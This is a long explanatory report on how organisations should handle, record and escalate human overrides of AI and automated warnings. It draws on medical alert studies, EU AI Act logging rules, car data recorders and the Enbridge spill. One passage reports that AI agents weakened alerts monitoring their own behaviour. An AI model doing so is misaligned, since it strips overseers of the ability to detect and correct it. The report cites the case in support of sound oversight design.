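The order of the options also seems to matter. In *Evaluation of Overridden Drug Utilization Review (DUR) Alerts*, Zhao, Schneider and Decker report that 73 pharmacists at nine American outpatient pharmacies overrode 93,010 alerts in three months. For 89.4 per cent of them, the pharmacists clicked "Clinician Reviewed", the first of four buttons. Even for 6,923 severe or contraindicated drug combinations, they added only 78 comments.

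Longer menus of override reasons do not solve the problem. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, collected 177 different reasons from ten American healthcare organisations. One organisation offered its clinicians 100. Many used one menu for every kind of drug alert, so a warning about two interacting drugs might include the option "patient is NOT pregnant". Clinicians gave such irrelevant reasons for nearly 85,000 overrides.

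In the same data, requiring a reason did not appear to reduce overrides. Clinicians overrode 92.7 per cent of alerts at the two organisations that always required a reason, and 89.6 per cent at the eight where a reason was optional. The organisations also differed in their alerts and software, so this was not a controlled test.

Some of the reasons were promises. In the most common category, with almost 800,000 overrides, clinicians said they would monitor the patient or take precautions, but at nearly every organisation they then had to order the monitoring separately and could forget. Others chose "defer to pharmacist", although the software did not necessarily notify the pharmacist. If the water company's menu includes "will check the bearing every four hours", choosing it should add those checks to the next shift's task list.

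Voluntary comments can be much more informative. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018), in *Cranky comments*, read samples of the comments that clinicians at a Boston hospital group typed when overriding alerts. They found that 62 of the 120 alert rules with at least ten comments each were broken and another 13 could be improved. One rule was meant to warn about low potassium in patients taking the heart drug digoxin. It also went off when the laboratory entered a word instead of a number, such as "hemolyzed" for a spoiled blood sample. After the hospital group repaired the rule, alerts fell from 977 a week to 474.

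Ranking the rules by a simple search of their comments for irritated words and punctuation put 16 faulty rules in the top 20, compared with about 12 expected by chance. Clinicians wrote "He is on beta blocker!" when a rule failed to recognise a drug the patient was already taking, and one wrote "you are stupid". The comments averaged 25 characters, so staff could read all of them every day. A compulsory comment box would probably have produced so much filler that the useful comments would have been hard to find.

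### Whether giving a reason improves the decision

Asking people to justify a decision can change it if they expect someone to read the justification. In a trial at 47 American primary care practices, published by Daniella Meeker and colleagues in 2016, software asked some doctors to justify prescribing antibiotics for respiratory infections that antibiotics do not help. The patient's record then showed the justification or stated that there was none. Inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2 to 5.2 per cent among these doctors and from 24.1 to 13.1 per cent in the control group, so the request for a justification accounts for about 7 percentage points of the fall.

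Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice despite evidence against it. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people working on a simulated flight task made fewer errors of this kind when they expected to account for their accuracy or overall performance. These participants had to answer for the whole result, whether or not they had followed the computer.

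Most override forms require a reason only from people who disagree with the software, which makes agreeing easier. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a flight-simulator study in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three-quarters of the pilots using it did so, compared with only a quarter of those using a traditional checklist. Requiring an explanation only from pilots who disagreed would have led more of them to shut down the wrong engine. If following the advice is drastic or hard to reverse, the organisation should ask for a reason whether the person accepts or overrides it.

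Requiring an explanation for an override may achieve little on its own. Since 2011, Kentucky law has required judges to consider a risk assessment when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. For defendants assessed as low or moderate risk, the recommended outcome was release without cash bail. Judges who departed from it had to explain why, but a phrase as short as "flight risk" was enough. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson found that bail-setting changed markedly after the reform, but releases rose only slightly and judges gradually returned to their old habits.

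The Kentucky law changed several things at once, so nobody can isolate the effect of the explanations. Still, a judge who writes "flight risk" is only giving a legal category, which doesn't show what the judge knew about this defendant that the assessment left out. It is harder to answer "What do you know that the software did not take into account?" with a stock phrase, though people who have to answer it 50 times a day will find one.

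On this evidence, the organisation should require a written reason only for overriding the few formal objections, and should show that reason to a colleague who will read it. For more common warnings, it can offer a short menu of reasons specific to the danger and an optional comment box.

### Requiring a second person

Asking someone else to approve an override works only if that person is available and has time to think. Slow approval has caused problems in hospitals. Many wards keep medicines in automated cabinets that normally release a drug after a pharmacist has checked the order, but nurses can override the check in an emergency. The review *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use* cites studies in which staff often overrode the check when nothing was urgent, leaving patients without its protection. Queues at the cabinets, unclear rules and poor training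 all contributed.

One proposal in the review is to let nurses override the cabinet's lock immediately for certain medical needs, but not merely to save time. An administrator could then see why people keep using the override. If most of them are waiting for late prescriptions, speeding up prescriptions will help more than a stricter lock.

The approver can develop alert fatigue too. A duty engineer who receives 30 requests a day to run doubtful pumps will soon approve them by habit, especially if they see only the manager's summary. The request should therefore include the original warning and its evidence. There should also be a rule for when the engineer doesn't answer. For example, if ten minutes pass without a reply and the town is running out of water, the manager might be allowed to proceed, with the attempted call recorded.

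### VioGén and overrides in one direction

An organisation can make an override easy in one direction and impossible in the other. Spain's interior ministry took this approach with VioGén, a system it launched in 2007 to help police protect women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer answers a set questionnaire about the case, and the software assigns a risk level, which determines the protection the woman receives. The officer may raise the level but not lower it.

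Officers rarely use this power. A 2022 external audit by the Eticas Foundation, a Spanish non-profit, reported that they kept the software's level in 95 per cent of cases. The figure predates VioGén 2, which the ministry introduced in 2025. The scores may usually have been sensible, or officers may have stopped questioning them. Either way, the power to raise a score protects few women if officers rarely use it.

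The rule makes sense if underestimating the danger, which may get a woman killed, is much worse than overestimating it, which mostly wastes police time. An officer who suspects that a score is too low can act on something the questionnaire missed, such as a victim's obvious terror. But police time is limited, so every inflated score leaves less of it for other women. An officer who disagrees with a high score but can't lower it may also be tempted to change the questionnaire answers instead. The Philadelphia alert created a similar temptation, since naming one kind of pneumonia cleared the block.

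Under a one-directional rule, people could be more cautious than the AI advisor without explaining why, and would face restrictions only when they wanted to be less cautious. The water company's manager could shut down a pump that the software rates as safe but would need approval to run one that it rates as dangerous. The organisation first has to be sure which direction is the cautious one. In Philadelphia, withholding an antibiotic looked cautious until patients went without treatment they needed. Similarly, shutting down a pump is not cautious if a hospital depends on its water.

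### Rules for temporary muting

Muting needs separate rules because it silences warnings before anyone has seen the evidence behind them.

Some muting is sensible. If mechanics are shaking a pump to test its mountings, 40 vibration warnings will only distract the control room from other pumps. Chemical plants and power stations have long had this problem. Two industrial standards, ISA-18.2 from the International Society of Automation and its international counterpart, IEC 62682, address it. They call an operator's temporary suppression of an alarm "shelving". Shelving has a time limit, the system identifies who shelved each alarm, and operators can call up a list of all alarms currently shelved.

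The standards treat two other kinds of suppression separately. Software can automatically suppress an alarm in conditions engineers have specified in advance, for example silencing a pump's low-flow alarm when the pump is switched off. Staff can also take an alarm out of service for maintenance, which involves its own authorisation. An AI advisor needs the same separation, because a manager who wants to silence a warning for an hour should not be able to use the procedure for retiring a faulty rule.

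Most of the protection comes from the time limit. Suppose the company has 20 pumps and the software gives ten true warnings a year, or half a warning per pump. Muting one pump for eight hours would hide a true warning about once in 2,200 times. If the manager forgot to lift the mute for a year, the company would miss half a true warning on average. The actual risk is higher in both cases, because people tend to mute the pumps that are already producing warnings.

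When the mute expires, the warnings should return automatically. A manager may renew the mute, but a third or fourth renewal suggests that the pump or the rule needs repair, so an engineer should have to approve it. In a trial by Samal and colleagues, doctors could choose "remind me next visit" without giving a reason, and they did so for 182 of the 1,243 alerts. In 18 of those cases they postponed the alert again, sometimes over several visits.

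A named person and a visible list matter most at a change of shift. A manager who arrives at ten in the evening and sees no warnings about pump 3 may assume the pump is fine. The screen should show who muted its vibration warnings at four o'clock, why, and when the warnings will resume. The advisor should also keep logging the muted warnings so that the new manager can read those from the past six hours.

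Industrial alarms are easier to mute precisely than an AI advisor's warnings. An alarm has a fixed identity and usually monitors one measurement. An advisor that writes in ordinary language may describe the same danger in several ways, or combine vibration with temperature and a maintenance report. Muting every message that contains the word "vibration" could miss some of the unwanted warnings and hide a new one about a cracked casing that mentions vibration. The mute should specify the equipment, the danger and the evidence the manager already knows about. If the bearing then starts to overheat, or the estimated probability of a burst doubles, the advisor should raise a new objection despite the mute.

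Coding agents often lack such limits. A developer who tires of permission prompts may permanently allow a whole class of commands. A safer version would let the agent edit files in one folder until six o'clock, show that permission on screen, and still make the agent stop before deleting anything that has no backup.

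## What the record should contain and who may change it

An override record should let someone who was not present work out what the decision-maker knew, did and intended. The software can fill in most of the record.

### A sample override record

The record below covers the water company's decision to run a vibrating pump through a hot weekend. All the details are fictional.

| Field | Entry | Question it helps to answer later |
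|---|---|---|
| Time of objection | Friday 10 July 2026, 16:12 | Did the warning come early enough to act on? |
| System version | Advisor 4.2, model of 2 June, rule set 31, warning threshold 2 per cent | Which software produced the warning, and has anyone changed it since? |
| Evidence available | Six days of readings from bearing B, with vibration rising from 2.8 to 6.1 mm per second. Repair reports on two earlier failures. No temperature readings, because the sensor failed on 7 July. | What could the advisor and the manager have known on Friday? |
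| Objection | "Do not run pump 3 this weekend. Vibration at bearing B has risen for six days. Two pumps with this pattern broke up." | Did the warning make the risk and the grounds clear? |
| Stated confidence | 12 per cent chance that the casing bursts before Monday 06:00 | How serious did the advisor rate the danger, and are such estimates accurate over many cases? |
| What the screen displayed | The text of the objection, without the 12 per cent figure, on control-room screen 2. No mute was active. | Did the manager see everything that the software stored? |
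| Whether anyone opened it | The manager opened the readings at 16:13 and closed them 38 seconds later. | Did the manager look at the evidence? |
| Decision | Override at 16:31: run pump 3 from Friday 18:00 to Monday 06:00 | What did the manager authorise, and for how long? |
| Person | Shift manager, staff code 2047 | Who made the decision, and did they have the authority? |
| Reason | Typed at 16:30: "Reservoir at 14 per cent. Standby pump in pieces. Will check bearing every four hours." | What did the manager weigh against the risk? |
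| Escalation | Call to the duty engineer at 16:20. No answer. The manager proceeded under the ten-minute rule. | Who else knew, and could anyone have stepped in? |
| Later outcome | Added on Monday 13 July by the maintenance supervisor: "Casing burst on Sunday at 11:05 and injured a technician. Last bearing check was on Saturday at 22:00." | Was the warning right, and did people carry out the plan? |

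The manager typed only 15 words. The software, the telephone system and the maintenance supervisor supplied the rest.

The record needs a separate field for what the screen displayed because software often stores more than it shows. Here the advisor calculated a 12 per cent chance of a burst, but the manager never saw the number. An investigator who read only the stored figure might wrongly conclude that the manager had knowingly accepted that risk.

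The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, recommends in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that auditors of human oversight check whether people would do better to make their own judgement before they see the system's output. An organisation that has people judge first should add a field for that judgement, so that a reviewer can see whether the advisor changed it.

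Opening times are weaker evidence. Thirty-eight seconds is long enough to study a graph, but the manager may have spent that time on the phone. If nobody had opened the readings, an investigator could at least rule out that the manager had examined them on that screen.

The outcome field is the most likely to stay empty, because people rarely think to report that a pump ran normally. The software should ask for the outcome on a fixed date, in this case Monday morning, whatever happened. It should also store the same fields when a manager follows an objection, so that the company can compare those cases with its overrides.

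### Preserving the evidence and the software version

The record should contain a copy of the evidence as it stood when the manager made the decision on Friday, not a link to a live database. Suppose an engineer discovers on Tuesday that the vibration sensor was reading 10 per cent too high and corrects the whole week's figures. The corrected figures describe the bearing more accurately, but they are a worse basis for judging the decision because nobody had them at the time. For the same reason, the record should note what evidence was missing. The advisor had no temperature readings, so a manager who had just touched the bearing housing might have had information that the advisor lacked.

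Rerunning updated software can mislead an investigator even more. If an August version rates Friday's readings at 1.5 per cent, below the threshold for a warning, it will look as if the advisor never warned the manager. If the record shows which version gave the warning, the investigator can ask the supplier for the old software, or at least know not to trust the rerun.

A version number alone may not be enough to reproduce an objection, because the output can also depend on the company's own rules and thresholds and, if the advisor uses a language model, on the model's written instructions and the documents it retrieved. A language model's output is also usually partly random, so the same version may phrase a warning differently the second time or leave it out. The software therefore has to save the exact text of the objection when it appears.

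*ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) classifies the ways companies' practices fall short of the EU's AI rules. One fault it lists is a log that lacks the version information needed to reproduce a result.

That information can be hard to get for a company that builds on another firm's model. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) argues that a company selling recruitment software built on another firm's general-purpose model may not receive the technical details it needs to show that it complies with the law. The buyer of an advisor has even less access, so its contract should require an identifier for each version and notice of every change.

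### Reasons written after the decision

Some people have to act before they can record their reasons. An officer with only a few minutes to judge a missile alarm, as Petrov had, cannot be expected to write an explanation in that time. A reason added later is still useful, but the record must show when the person wrote it.

Memory changes once people know how things turned out. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of historical events. Those who knew the outcome rated it as more predictable than those who did not, even when he asked them to answer as if they had not known. A manager who explains Friday's override on Monday may sincerely remember being more worried about the hospital's water supply, or less worried about the bearing, than they were.

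The value of a late reason depends mainly on whether the person wrote it before or after learning the outcome. A reason typed 40 minutes after the override, while the pump is still running normally, is worth nearly as much as one typed beforehand. The software should timestamp every addition and label anything written after the outcome. If the manager adds on Monday that the hospital depended on pump 3, an investigator can check this against Friday's phone calls. But the software should not put it in the box for Friday's reason, which should stay empty if the manager gave none that day.

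### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets rules on logging and human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI used in recruitment and credit assessment, and safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, explains that a safety component is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Pump software sold in the EU to prevent burst casings would therefore probably qualify, while software sold only to improve performance would not.

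The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text. Four of the Act's articles matter most for override records.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, and events that help the provider and deployer monitor the system in use.

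**Article 14** covers human oversight. The provider must supply the system so that the people overseeing it can, as appropriate and proportionate, decide not to use it or "disregard, override or reverse" its output. They must also be able to stop it safely and stay aware of automation bias.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs under their control, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance must keep the logs with their other regulatory documents.

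None of these articles expressly requires a record of each override and its reason. Article 14 protects a person's ability to override the system but does not require a record of its use. Article 12 may cover some overrides indirectly, because a series of them can be a sign that the system is unsafe, and a regulator could then treat them as relevant events. But an automatic log may miss a manager who reads the warning and then starts the pump from a wall switch. Article 12 also does not mention the reasons for overrides.

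The Act comes closest to requiring such a record for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The European Commission's *Article 12* lists the minimum contents of these logs: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. Article 14 generally requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for police, migration, border control and asylum. Even for these systems, the Act does not require the people who reject a match to say why.

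The Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record for other systems, according to the appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping*. Driouich and colleagues treat six fields as mandatory: the system's identity, the time, a reference to the input, the output, the operator's identity and any risk flags. The Act contains no such list. A company that stored only these six would know what the advisor had warned about and who was on duty, but not whether that person had followed the warning.

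### When the EU rules apply

The Act's logging and oversight rules do not apply yet because an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment, credit and water supply, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices.

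For machinery, the European Commission must write separate AI safety requirements that reflect the Act's rules, including the rule on keeping logs. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

A system on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly on or after that date. A company that installs an advisor in 2026 and never changes it significantly might therefore never have to meet the logging rules, even though it needs to reconstruct its decisions as much as a company that must meet them. But providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

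### Unfinished logging standards

Companies often rely on technical standards to turn general legal duties into specifications. The main international standard for AI logs is ISO/IEC 24970. According to ISO's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, it covers common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported on 5 June that the standard had reached its final draft but was not finished. ISO lists it as "under publication" on an undated page, with final production steps that take up to seven weeks.

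The European version will take longer. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* lists a forecast publication date of 14 June 2027. Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are also preparing a separate logging standard, which Smith links to Article 12 of the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* shows that this draft went out for comment on 28 May 2026, with publication forecast for 30 May 2027. The German standards body, DIN, published a companion draft on human oversight in August, and its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) gives 7 October 2026 as the deadline for comments.

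If the forecasts hold, companies will have about six months between the European logging standards and the first legal deadline. Anyone who installs an advisor before the standards are finished will have to choose the record's fields without them. They should include the decision and the reason for it from the start, because neither can be recovered later from a log of the software's output.

### The data recorder in automated cars

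Carmakers already have to record how control passes between a machine and a person. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, covers automated lane-keeping systems, which steer, brake and accelerate on motorways without the driver's constant attention. When such a system reaches its limits, it issues a "transition demand", a request for the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, which normally brings it to a stop. Except after a severe failure, the car waits at least ten seconds after the demand before starting the manoeuvre.

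The regulation requires a recorder called the Data Storage System for Automated Driving. For each takeover request, the recorder stores a cause:

- a planned event, such as the approach of a motorway exit
- an unplanned event, such as unexpected roadworks
- a driver who is unavailable, has left the seat or has unfastened the seat belt
- a system failure
- a driver pressing the brake or accelerator.

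The recorder also stores how the driver switched the system off. One code is for using the off control, and others are for taking over by steering, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. Other entries cover collisions, emergency manoeuvres, minimum risk manoeuvres and severe failures. The recorder also stores when the car reduced or suppressed the driver's input, which the regulation allows if that input is about to cause a collision.

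Each entry includes the date and the time to the second, and investigators must be able to identify the software version installed at the time. If the recorder shows a takeover request at 14:02:10 and the driver steering at 14:02:17, the driver took about seven seconds to respond. The data must be protected against manipulation and remain retrievable after a serious crash. When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest.

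The regulation does not require this recorder to store the camera or radar data behind a takeover request, the car's location, or the driver's identity or reason for intervening. An investigator can therefore tell from these entries alone that a driver overrode the car by steering, but not whether the driver was avoiding a tyre in the road. Cars have a separate event data recorder for the seconds around a crash, but its data do not explain ordinary interventions.

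Some of these omissions make sense for a car. Drivers cannot type an explanation while they steer, and a recorder that leaves out names and locations reveals less about where people go. But a pump manager usually has time to give a reason, and the water company can afford to store the readings. The company could still copy the short list of events, the fixed causes and the version attached to every entry. If its software can also block a pump from starting, the company should record each block, as the car does when it suppresses the driver's input.

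### Making changes visible

People will find mistakes in an override record, so the company needs a way to correct it without letting anyone rewrite it. Append-only storage does this by accepting new entries but no edits or deletions. If the manager typed the wrong pump number, the correction goes in a new entry that refers to the old one, and both remain readable.

A hash chain makes tampering easier to detect. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a text, and even a tiny change to the text produces a different code. For each entry, the software calculates a code from the entry's contents and the code of the entry before it:

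code of entry n = hash(code of entry n − 1, contents of entry n).

If someone changes entry 40, its contents no longer match its code. Recalculating that code breaks the match with entry 41, and so on to the end of the chain. A person with full control of the system could recalculate all the codes, so the company should send the latest one every day to an outsider, such as its auditor. If anyone then rewrote an old entry, the chain would no longer match the auditor's copy.

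The chain cannot show whether an entry was true when written, or reveal a warning that never reached the store. To make missing warnings detectable, the advisor should number its objections as it issues them. If the last objection of the year is number 200 and the record contains only 198 objections, someone needs to find out what happened to the other two.

### Separate custody and access

Nobody whose conduct the record describes should control it. That excludes the manager, who may have made a bad decision, the supplier, who may have sold faulty software, and the head of maintenance, who may have refused to pay for a second standby pump. It also excludes the AI advisor. *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure in October 2026 that its AI agents had weakened alerts about their own conduct. This is a reason to keep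 such records in separate custody.

The company could give custody of the record to its records office or internal auditors, while a small company could use an outside service. The advisor would use an account that can add entries to the store but cannot change or delete them. Even the custodian's technical staff should need a second department's approval to delete an entry, and the store should log the deletion.

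Different people also need to see different parts of the record.

| Who | What they may read | What they may add |
|---|---|---|
| AI advisor | Earlier entries needed for the current warning | Objections, evidence and display times |
| Decision-maker | Objections at their own station and their own past decisions | Decisions, reasons and later comments |
| Duty engineer | Objections sent for approval, with the evidence | An answer and its reason |
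| Analyst who tunes the warnings | All cases, with codes instead of names | Findings on whether warnings were right |
| Accident investigator | The full record of the case, with names | Findings about the accident |
| Supplier | Technical details of faulty warnings, without staff names | Notices of software changes |
| Custodian | Storage and access logs, and individual records when necessary | Notes of repairs and deletions |

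The store should log who reads a record as well as who adds to it. Otherwise a manager could browse a colleague's overrides before a promotion round without anyone noticing.

Public authorities have their own rights of access under the AI Act. Article 21 lets an authority obtain the logs a provider controls if it gives reasons for its request. Article 77, as amended, lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, obtain information through the market surveillance authority. That authority may have to request the information from the provider or deployer.

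### How long to keep the record

Keeping the record for six months may be enough for a pump warning, which usually proves right or wrong within days. It is too short for a warning about a loan if the borrower defaults after three years, or for a warning about a possible tumour on a scan that a doctor dismissed. The organisation should normally keep the full record until it knows the outcome and the time for investigations and complaints has passed. After an accident, the custodian should stop deleting any records that may be relevant to it.

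The Act treats descriptions of a system differently from logs of what it did. Article 18 requires the provider to keep technical documentation for ten years after putting the system on the market. An investigator in the third year might therefore find documents describing how the advisor was supposed to work but no log of what it told anyone.

Parts of the record can expire at different times. The water company might remove names after two years but keep the pump type, stated confidence, decision and outcome for as long as it uses the advisor. EU data protection law allows organisations to keep data about identifiable people only as long as they need it for their stated purposes, so the company cannot keep names just because they might be useful one day.

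Append-only storage doesn't allow records to be removed, so one way to delete personal details is to encrypt them with a different key for each record and store the keys elsewhere. When a record's time limit expires, the custodian destroys its key. The unreadable text stays in place, so the hash chain still matches. The company should check whether its data protection authority accepts this as deletion, and it still has to delete any readable copies that staff have exported to spreadsheets.

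### The privacy of employees and third parties

Companies could use override records to monitor staff. An entry showing that a manager looked at a graph for 38 seconds may help explain an accident, but a year of such entries would also let the company rank its managers by reading speed, which measures neither care nor judgement.

Article 26 of the AI Act requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. Deployers must also use the provider's information about the system when data protection law requires them to assess its effects on privacy. The company should tell staff exactly which uses of the record it rules out, and restrict access accordingly. It should also collect only what it needs to understand a decision, and so leave out webcam footage of the control room, which would mostly reveal information about the manager.

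Fear of the record can discourage overrides even if nobody misuses it. The EDPS recounts that between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment advisers could override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three groups, but some local managers discouraged or forbade this because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. The EDPS advises organisations to ask why the system produced more alerts than people could manage, rather than scapegoat the person on duty.

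The record may also contain information about people who never use the advisor, such as patients, job applicants or victims of crime. Copying a patient's whole chart into every override record would preserve the evidence but expose it to engineers who have no reason to read it. Instead, the hospital can save a fixed copy of the relevant pages in its medical records system, where the usual access rules apply, and put only a reference number and a hash in the override record. An authorised investigator can then retrieve the pages and use the hash to check that nobody has altered them.

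Free text is harder to control because a doctor might explain an override by mentioning something a patient's husband said in confidence. Designers can put a request beside the reason box to leave out such details unless they affected the decision, and someone should remove names from the text before analysts see it. In the pump record, the outcome field needs to include the technician's injury from the burst, but the diagnosis belongs in the accident file.

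## Passing an overruled objection up the organisation

In the sample record, the shift manager phoned the duty engineer about pump 3, got no answer and went ahead after ten minutes. As far as the record shows, nobody else heard about the warning until the casing burst on Sunday. To prevent the accident, someone with the authority to stop the pump would have had to learn of the override while the pump was still running.

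### What an escalation rule has to settle

An escalation rule specifies which overruled objections go up the organisation, who receives them, how quickly that person must answer, and whether work pauses until they do.

Most overrides should go no further than the log, since the duty engineer can develop alert fatigue too. An override is worth sending when a mistake would be serious and hard to undo, or when the same warning keeps coming back.

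Whoever receives the objection needs the authority to stop the work and enough knowledge to judge the evidence. One named person is better than a mailing list, because each reader of a list can assume that somebody else has replied.

The time limit should depend on when the harm could begin. In the sample record, the ten-minute limit ended the search for a second opinion at 16:30, but the pump did not start until 18:00, so the software had another 90 minutes to try the engineer's deputy or the operations director. It then had 41 hours before the casing burst. Even if the manager has to proceed without an answer, the software should keep calling until someone replies.

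Whether the work should wait depends on the cost of the delay. In the earlier example, a burst casing cost £100,000 and a weekend without the pump cost £2,000. The advisor put the chance of a burst at 12 per cent, so the expected harm was £12,000, and stopping the pump would have saved £10,000 on average. If the engineer would stop such a pump half the time, the engineer's answer is worth £5,000, and the company should wait if the delay costs less than that. If losing the pump cost more than £12,000, as it might in a drought, the manager would be right to run it, and on these figures there would be no reason to wait.

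### A worked escalation rule

Few managers will do that calculation on a Friday afternoon. The water company could instead have the software score each override by adding up three numbers:

- **Severity:** 1 if the harm is mostly money or inconvenience, 2 if someone could be injured, 3 if people could die or the harm could spread to the public.
- **Reversibility:** 0 if staff can fully undo the harm, 1 if they can partly undo it, 2 if they cannot.
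- **Repeated warnings:** 1 for each earlier warning about the same danger that nobody has resolved, up to 3. A promised precaution that nobody carried out counts as another warning.

| Total | Who hears of the override | Does the work wait? |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Nobody else. The software stores the record. | No |
| 3 | The duty engineer, by the end of the shift | No |
| 4–5 | The duty engineer at once, then the deputy and the operations director if nobody answers within ten minutes | Yes, unless waiting is itself dangerous |
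| 6–8 | The duty engineer and the operations director at once | Yes, until both have read the evidence and agreed. Work already under way stops. |

On Friday, pump 3 scores 2 for a possible injury, 2 because an injury is irreversible, and 0 for repeated warnings. The total is 4, so the engineer should answer before the pump starts. With the reservoir at 14 per cent, the manager might still be justified in starting it while the software works through the list.

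The manager also promised to check the bearing every four hours, but the last check was on Saturday at 22:00. When nobody does the 02:00 check, the total rises to 5 and the software calls the engineer again. When nobody does the 06:00 check either, five hours before the casing burst, the total reaches 6 and whoever is on duty must stop the pump unless the engineer and the director both agree to keep it running.

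A warning should count as repeated even if different people received it on different shifts. It should also stay open after the alarm stops, until someone has found and recorded the cause.

The scores are a matter of judgement, so the company should try the rule on last year's overrides before adopting it. If the operations director would have received 40 calls, the thresholds are probably too low. One weakness of adding the numbers is that a trivial warning that has come back three times scores 4 and would wake the engineer. A warning that reaches 4 mainly through repetition may come from a faulty rule in the software, so a copy should go to the analyst who tunes it.

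### The Enbridge Line 6B spill

On 25 July 2010, an oil pipeline run by the Canadian company Enbridge burst in a wetland near Marshall, Michigan. For more than 17 hours, staff in the company's Edmonton control room did not realise it had burst. The US transport accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reported in *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012) that about 843,444 gallons (3.2 million litres) of crude oil escaped. Enbridge pumped 81 per cent of it into the broken line during two restarts the next morning. About 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to the oil, and the clean-up cost more than $767 million.

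Enbridge's leak-detection software compared the amount of oil entering the line with the amount leaving it and raised an alarm when they didn't match. Pressure sensors also triggered alarms. These alarms indicated a condition rather than an objection to a decision, but staff had to use them to decide whether the line was safe to run.

They blamed the alarms on column separation, a bubble of vapour that forms where oil does not fill the pipe. Column separation and a burst produce much the same readings but call for opposite responses. Pumping in more oil closes a bubble, but if the pipe has burst, it feeds the spill.

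| Time | What happened | How staff explained or handled it |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday 17:58 | The line burst during a planned shutdown, and three alarms appeared almost at once. | The operator put them down to the shutdown. |
| 18:03 | The software gave a severe leak alarm. | An analyst blamed column separation. The alarm cleared by itself because the oil had stopped flowing. |
| 20:00–20:30 | A new shift took over, with a handover by word of mouth. | The incoming shift lead later said that nobody had mentioned the leak alarm. |
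| Monday 04:04–05:03 | Staff restarted the line, and the leak alarms returned repeatedly. | A second analyst also blamed column separation, and staff kept pumping. |
| 07:20–07:52 | Staff restarted the line again, and more leak alarms followed. | The analyst had called the earlier alarm "false", and a supervisor had told the shift lead to try again. |
| 10:16 | A shift lead asked a regional manager whether to send someone to walk along the line. | The manager thought not, and said that he was happy for them to start the line again. |
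| 11:17 | A gas company worker phoned to report oil in a creek. | Staff began closing valves within a minute or so. |

### Why the ten-minute rule failed

Enbridge already had strict rules. Operators who saw one or two signs of a leak had to rule out a leak within ten minutes or shut the line down. If they saw three or more, they had to shut it down immediately, and the shift lead had to make emergency notifications. Another procedure gave them ten minutes to clear a column separation. The ten-minute limit followed a 1991 accident in which another Enbridge line spilled 1.7 million gallons in Minnesota (The Tyee, 2012). Managers believed that a leak could do only limited damage in ten minutes.

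On Sunday evening there were three signs of a leak, but the line was already shutting down as planned, so there was nothing left to stop. Nobody made the emergency notifications. On Monday, staff used a draft procedure that managers had not approved. It allowed them to pump past the ten-minute limit if they first worked out how long the line would take to fill. The shift lead estimated 20 minutes, but the pumps ran for nearly an hour. One operator told investigators that staff had become used to exceeding the limit.

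The staff on duty had some reason to suspect column separation. Leak alarms during startups and shutdowns had often been harmless, and few of the staff had dealt with a burst. One analyst also realised that the software had the wrong settings for a pumping station that was out of use, which made the software's alarms less believable.

But better evidence was available. Pressure just beyond Marshall stayed near zero. Oil was entering the line at about 396,000 gallons an hour, yet only 71,062 gallons had reached the far end when staff ended the first restart. The land around Marshall was fairly flat, which made column separation less likely, and leak alarms on this line had been rare. The operator wondered aloud whether the line had drained, "or else I'm leaking. One of the two."

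Operators had the authority to stop the line without fear of punishment, and staff did consult people above them. The operator asked the shift lead and the analyst, the shift lead phoned the supervisor, and the next shift phoned the regional manager. But they all relied on the analysts' explanation. An analyst's job was to judge whether an alarm was valid, but the one on duty overnight also proposed a cause and a remedy. The NTSB concluded that he had in effect become the team's leader, and that the supervisor lacked the technical knowledge to question him. Several people therefore approved the restarts on the basis of one person's assessment of the alarms.

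The terminal operator in Sarnia, at the far end of the line, told investigators that he had warned both shift leads and the analyst of a possible leak. He said the analyst dismissed the idea and that he himself was too busy with other problems to pursue it.

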